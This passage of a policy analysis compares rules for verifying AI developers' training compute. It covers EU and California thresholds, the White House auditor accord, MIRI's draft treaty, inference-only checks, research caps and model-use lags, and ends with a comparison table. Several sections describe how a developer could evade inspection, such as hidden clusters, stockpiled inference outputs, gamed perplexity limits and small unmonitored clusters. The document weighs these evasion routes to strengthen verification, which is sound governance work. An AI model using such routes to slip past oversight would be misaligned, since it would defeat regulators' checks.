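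The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers choose how to estimate a model's training compute, as long as they believe the figure is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. This matters little for a rule that only assigns duties, because a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. The same margin would seriously weaken a compute budget. A developer allowed to spend 20 per cent of its compute on model development could declare 20 per cent and use 26, a difference of 60,000 chips in a fleet of a million H100s.

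California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at a task. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers count the operations themselves, and the law specifies no margin of error.

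Checking these counts means verifying the amount of compute a developer has declared for a run and verifying that it has left no run undeclared. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, treats these as separate tasks. Its suggested methods include comparing hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Comparing estimates can expose a false figure for a declared run, but only the other two methods could reveal an undeclared one.

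An inspector can do the first task without knowing anything about the rest of the developer's fleet. The second is much harder at the EU's threshold. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP by showing that the unexplained compute is too small for one, an inspector would have to account for all but 0.08 per cent of what a million H100s did in a year. No method tested so far comes close. Random checks are more realistic. If the run lasted 90 days, about 930 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

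Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, a task that doesn't require precise figures. They also propose that a provider notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training, the main stage of training. The Commission would start with a forecast of the compute and could ask for the measured total later.

### Auditors with no chips to count

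In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and in December they set dates for carrying it out. Each is also due to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when an independent board committee should also meet to review compliance.

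None of these commitments mentions compute, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could satisfy the accord without seeing a list of chips. Still, a company that has already hired an auditor could fairly easily add compute to the auditor's tasks.

California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose compute figures, but Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include them in the frameworks they publish under the law. Companies would then move these disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports.

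### The case for leaving small users alone

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid more precise and intrusive checks on smaller users. At the bottom of that range, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 per cent utilization perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's, so the scheme covers enough compute to enforce a limit at either threshold.

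Baker and colleagues also warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the verifying. One of their safeguards is to restrict verification to large-scale use. Inspectors would never check a university laboratory with 64 chips, which makes the scheme easier to accept for people who distrust the inspectors.

This choice weakens any rule about research. A cap on research, for example, depends on knowing what a developer's small jobs were. In the earlier example of a developer with about 46,000 research jobs a month, the average job took 10,000 H100-hours, while the smallest use in the 60-day example takes 2.9 million. An inspector working at that larger scale could measure a large data centre's total compute use, but would have no reason to identify the thousands of small jobs that made up the total.

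### The case for counting everything

Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development requires verifying all of a company's compute, even if the rule doesn't mention compute. Otherwise, the company could break the rule on chips that auditors can't see, or mislead them about the chips they can see. For example, it could turn off required monitoring of AI agents on a hidden cluster, or start a training run there without the required approval. Lifland has medium confidence in this argument.

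The exception is a rule that shuts the chips down, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre is off without knowing what any job was for. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

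Lifland is right that hidden compute threatens every rule, but the amount that matters varies enormously from rule to rule. If runs above 10²⁶ FLOP need approval, a hidden cluster matters only if it can complete a run of that size. A ban on using a new model inside the company takes far less hidden compute to break. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight H100s, so a single server in a fleet of a million chips would be enough, and no ledger is accurate to eight chips in a million. But the AI researchers running on one server wouldn't speed up a large company much, so an inspector could reasonably look only for hidden use big enough to make a difference.

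So "all compute" in Lifland's argument has to mean all compute above some minimum size, which depends on the rule. For approval of individual runs, the argument supports a good inventory and enough checks to rule out a large gap in it. The reason to also sort jobs by purpose is to enforce a limit on research, which would address Lifland's separate worry about a software overhang. Dean and Larsen are more cautious about rules that don't restrict compute, and call full accounting "highly desirable" for those.

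### Finding violations without a ledger

Some methods look directly for prohibited training runs without adding up a developer's total compute. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that large training runs need so many specialised chips that they leave a large physical and logistical footprint. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post whose title refers to anti-money-laundering checks, proposes tracking key points in AI infrastructure for signs that someone is preparing or carrying out a large run. An inspector could do this from outside, and might find a hidden site missing from developers' ledgers.

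On known sites, an inspector could also make large runs impractical. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on pods like Scher and Thiergart's, with a design that allows each chip enough outside traffic for inference but too little for frontier training. A developer could still try to train, but the design is meant to make a model ten times the size of current ones too expensive. The paper is a vendor's design brief, and the design is untested. Like other pods, it would do little to stop small experiments.

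Reports from staff are the most direct challenge to Lifland's argument. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification and think a full version of any one could verify compliance on its own. Three of the layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The AI Futures Project, which also published Lifland's argument, wrote in August 2026 that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. It still preferred auditors with extensive access.

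That August concession seems too generous for a budget. Hardly anyone at a large company would know from their own work whether research had taken 15 or 21 per cent of the compute that quarter, so somebody would still have to measure the total. The concession is more convincing for a limit on single runs, since many people would know about a secret run on 32,000 chips. Staff reports, physical signatures and random checks could together enforce such a limit reasonably well within one country, without a complete account of the developer's compute.

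Staff reports are less dependable between rival states, because an engineer on a secret state project risks much more by speaking out and may believe in the project.

### A low limit with a small-cluster exemption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the size of training runs and restrict research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

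A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP per training run requires nearly the same coverage as full accounting. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilization pass that limit in 42 minutes, so any gap in the records of a large fleet could hide a violation. The draft would therefore bring almost all AI chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. They would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, but would not have to reconcile every compute total.

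The exemption covers clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same utilization, it would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, and it would be unmonitored. About 20 of these clusters could reach the banned level in 90 days if linking them wasted no computing power, or about 200 if it wasted 90 per cent. The cut-off is therefore a strong barrier to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but a much weaker one to runs at the draft's own thresholds.

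Small clusters could also run many experiments. To address these, the draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to check the ban. It sets no compute budget for research, so inspectors don't need to measure how much research takes place. According to the draft's summary, verification could leak sensitive information and the agreement would impose costs on industry.

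### Inference first, training later

Plan A, the international proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would first verify that chips only run permitted models and later verify training, according to *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026). This order suits the available tools, because signature monitors work best on chips where all training is forbidden, and the working prototypes for cryptographic proofs cover inference. In the first stage, inspectors don't have to measure training compute, because no training is permitted.

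Lui cautions against relying mainly on this first stage, technically or politically, because inference-only checks support only a complete pause. Training checks are arguably more demanding, but they would allow some training to continue, for example up to a FLOP limit. If governments neglect training checks, they could reach the end of a pause with no way to verify anything milder, and would then have to extend the pause or let training resume unchecked. Lui still sees some use in inference-only checks and doesn't recommend going straight to training checks.

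Inference-only checks also miss part of AI development. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates many attempts, which is inference. During a pause, a company could use a permitted model to produce attempts and synthetic data, then train on them once the pause ends. The AI Futures Project lists this stockpiling and continued improvements in inference efficiency among the biggest pitfalls of requiring all compute to go to outside customers.

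*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift in AI from scaling up pre-training to scaling up inference. The effect on governance depends on whether the extra inference serves customers or forms part of training inside the laboratory. As that shift continues, inspectors who confirm that a chip "only does inference" will learn less about whether its owner is developing a new model.

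Stricter versions of the first stage might close some of this gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes rerunning outputs closely enough to cut hidden channels below 0.01 per cent of their capacity, which would stop developers from smuggling out the attempts. It also proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked around such measures, unless AI sped up the research. Wiping memory that often looks impractical for now, since Amodo Design estimated that a single tray would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Neither measure would stop a company from saving the outputs of declared work for later.

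### Caps, taxes and published research

Checking Dean and Larsen's 15 per cent cap on capabilities research requires accounting for all of a developer's compute and sorting every job by purpose, but the cap places no limit on any single run. A company with a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days. If it did no other capabilities research for a year, it could put about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP into one model and stay within the cap.

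*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes combining a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on research below the cap, and a limit on individual runs as a backstop against evasion. The limit on runs takes little extra work to check, because an auditor who already has the full compute ledger can pick out the large runs from it. It would also reduce the damage from bad accounting, since a company that hid some research compute from the auditors would still risk discovery if it tried to combine that compute into one large run.

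Errors matter less under the tax than under the cap. When a company is near the cap, a small error can change whether auditors find that it broke the law. Under the tax, if auditors miss 6 per cent of a company's research, the company underpays by about 6 per cent, or somewhat more if the rate is progressive. Auditors would still have to separate research from other work, and companies would have a constant reason to dispute the boundary.

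The AI Futures Project would avoid part of that argument by requiring a company to publish the results of all research done under its proposed minimum for safety research, and most of the code. A company that did capabilities research under this label would pay for the compute and hand the findings to its competitors. Auditors would then mainly check that the work had been published, and wouldn't need to judge its purpose as closely. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of 5 per cent of compute, in case companies found a way to misuse the rule, and later raise it to perhaps 25 per cent. However, safety researchers might avoid using the company's best methods, because they would have to reveal them.

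### Limits on using new models

Companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, so a government could also restrict which models they use for it. An AI Futures Project proposal would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. To enforce this lag, auditors would have to know which model each internal job used and decide whether the job counted as AI research. They would have to add up the compute only to make sure that no large amount was hidden.

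Inspectors would not need to measure the scale of research to enforce the lag. A company could train models of any size and run as many experiments as its chips allowed, provided that any AI helping with the research was an older model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would have longer-term benefits. The combination is also the hardest rule to inspect, because auditors would need to know the size of every research job and which model was used for it.

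A limit could instead apply to the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls a simple version of this good but not as good as other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure. Inspectors could test each declared model without a ledger of compute, but they would need another method to find undeclared models.

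The table below compares the main rules for a developer with a million H100s. Where a rule sets no accepted error, the third column gives the error that would start to defeat the rule's purpose.

| Rule | Required coverage | Tolerable error | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | Declared models, plus a search for undeclared runs | 30% in the provider's estimate | Low: the size and timing of some models |
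| California threshold, 10²⁶ operations | Declared models, plus a search for undeclared runs | None stated; matters only near the threshold | Low: the developer counts for itself |
| White House accord | No compute | Not applicable | Depends on what each auditor may see |
| Approval of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | All chips that could join such a run | 0.8% of a year's compute unexplained, or more if inspectors also search for runs | Moderate: plans for large runs |
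| Draft treaty, ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Almost none: 42 minutes of the fleet's work is enough for a violation | High: inspectors have physical access and interview researchers |
| Plan A's first stage, inference only | Nearly all chips, to show that none are training | Little for training; the amount of inference can stay unmeasured | Low to moderate if sealed reruns or proofs work |
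| Dean and Larsen's 15% cap | All compute, sorted by purpose | About six percentage points, if a true share of 21% is acceptable | High: research projects and customer traffic |
| Nine-month lag on models used for research | The model and purpose behind every internal job | Hidden use too small to speed up research | High: how the company automates its research |
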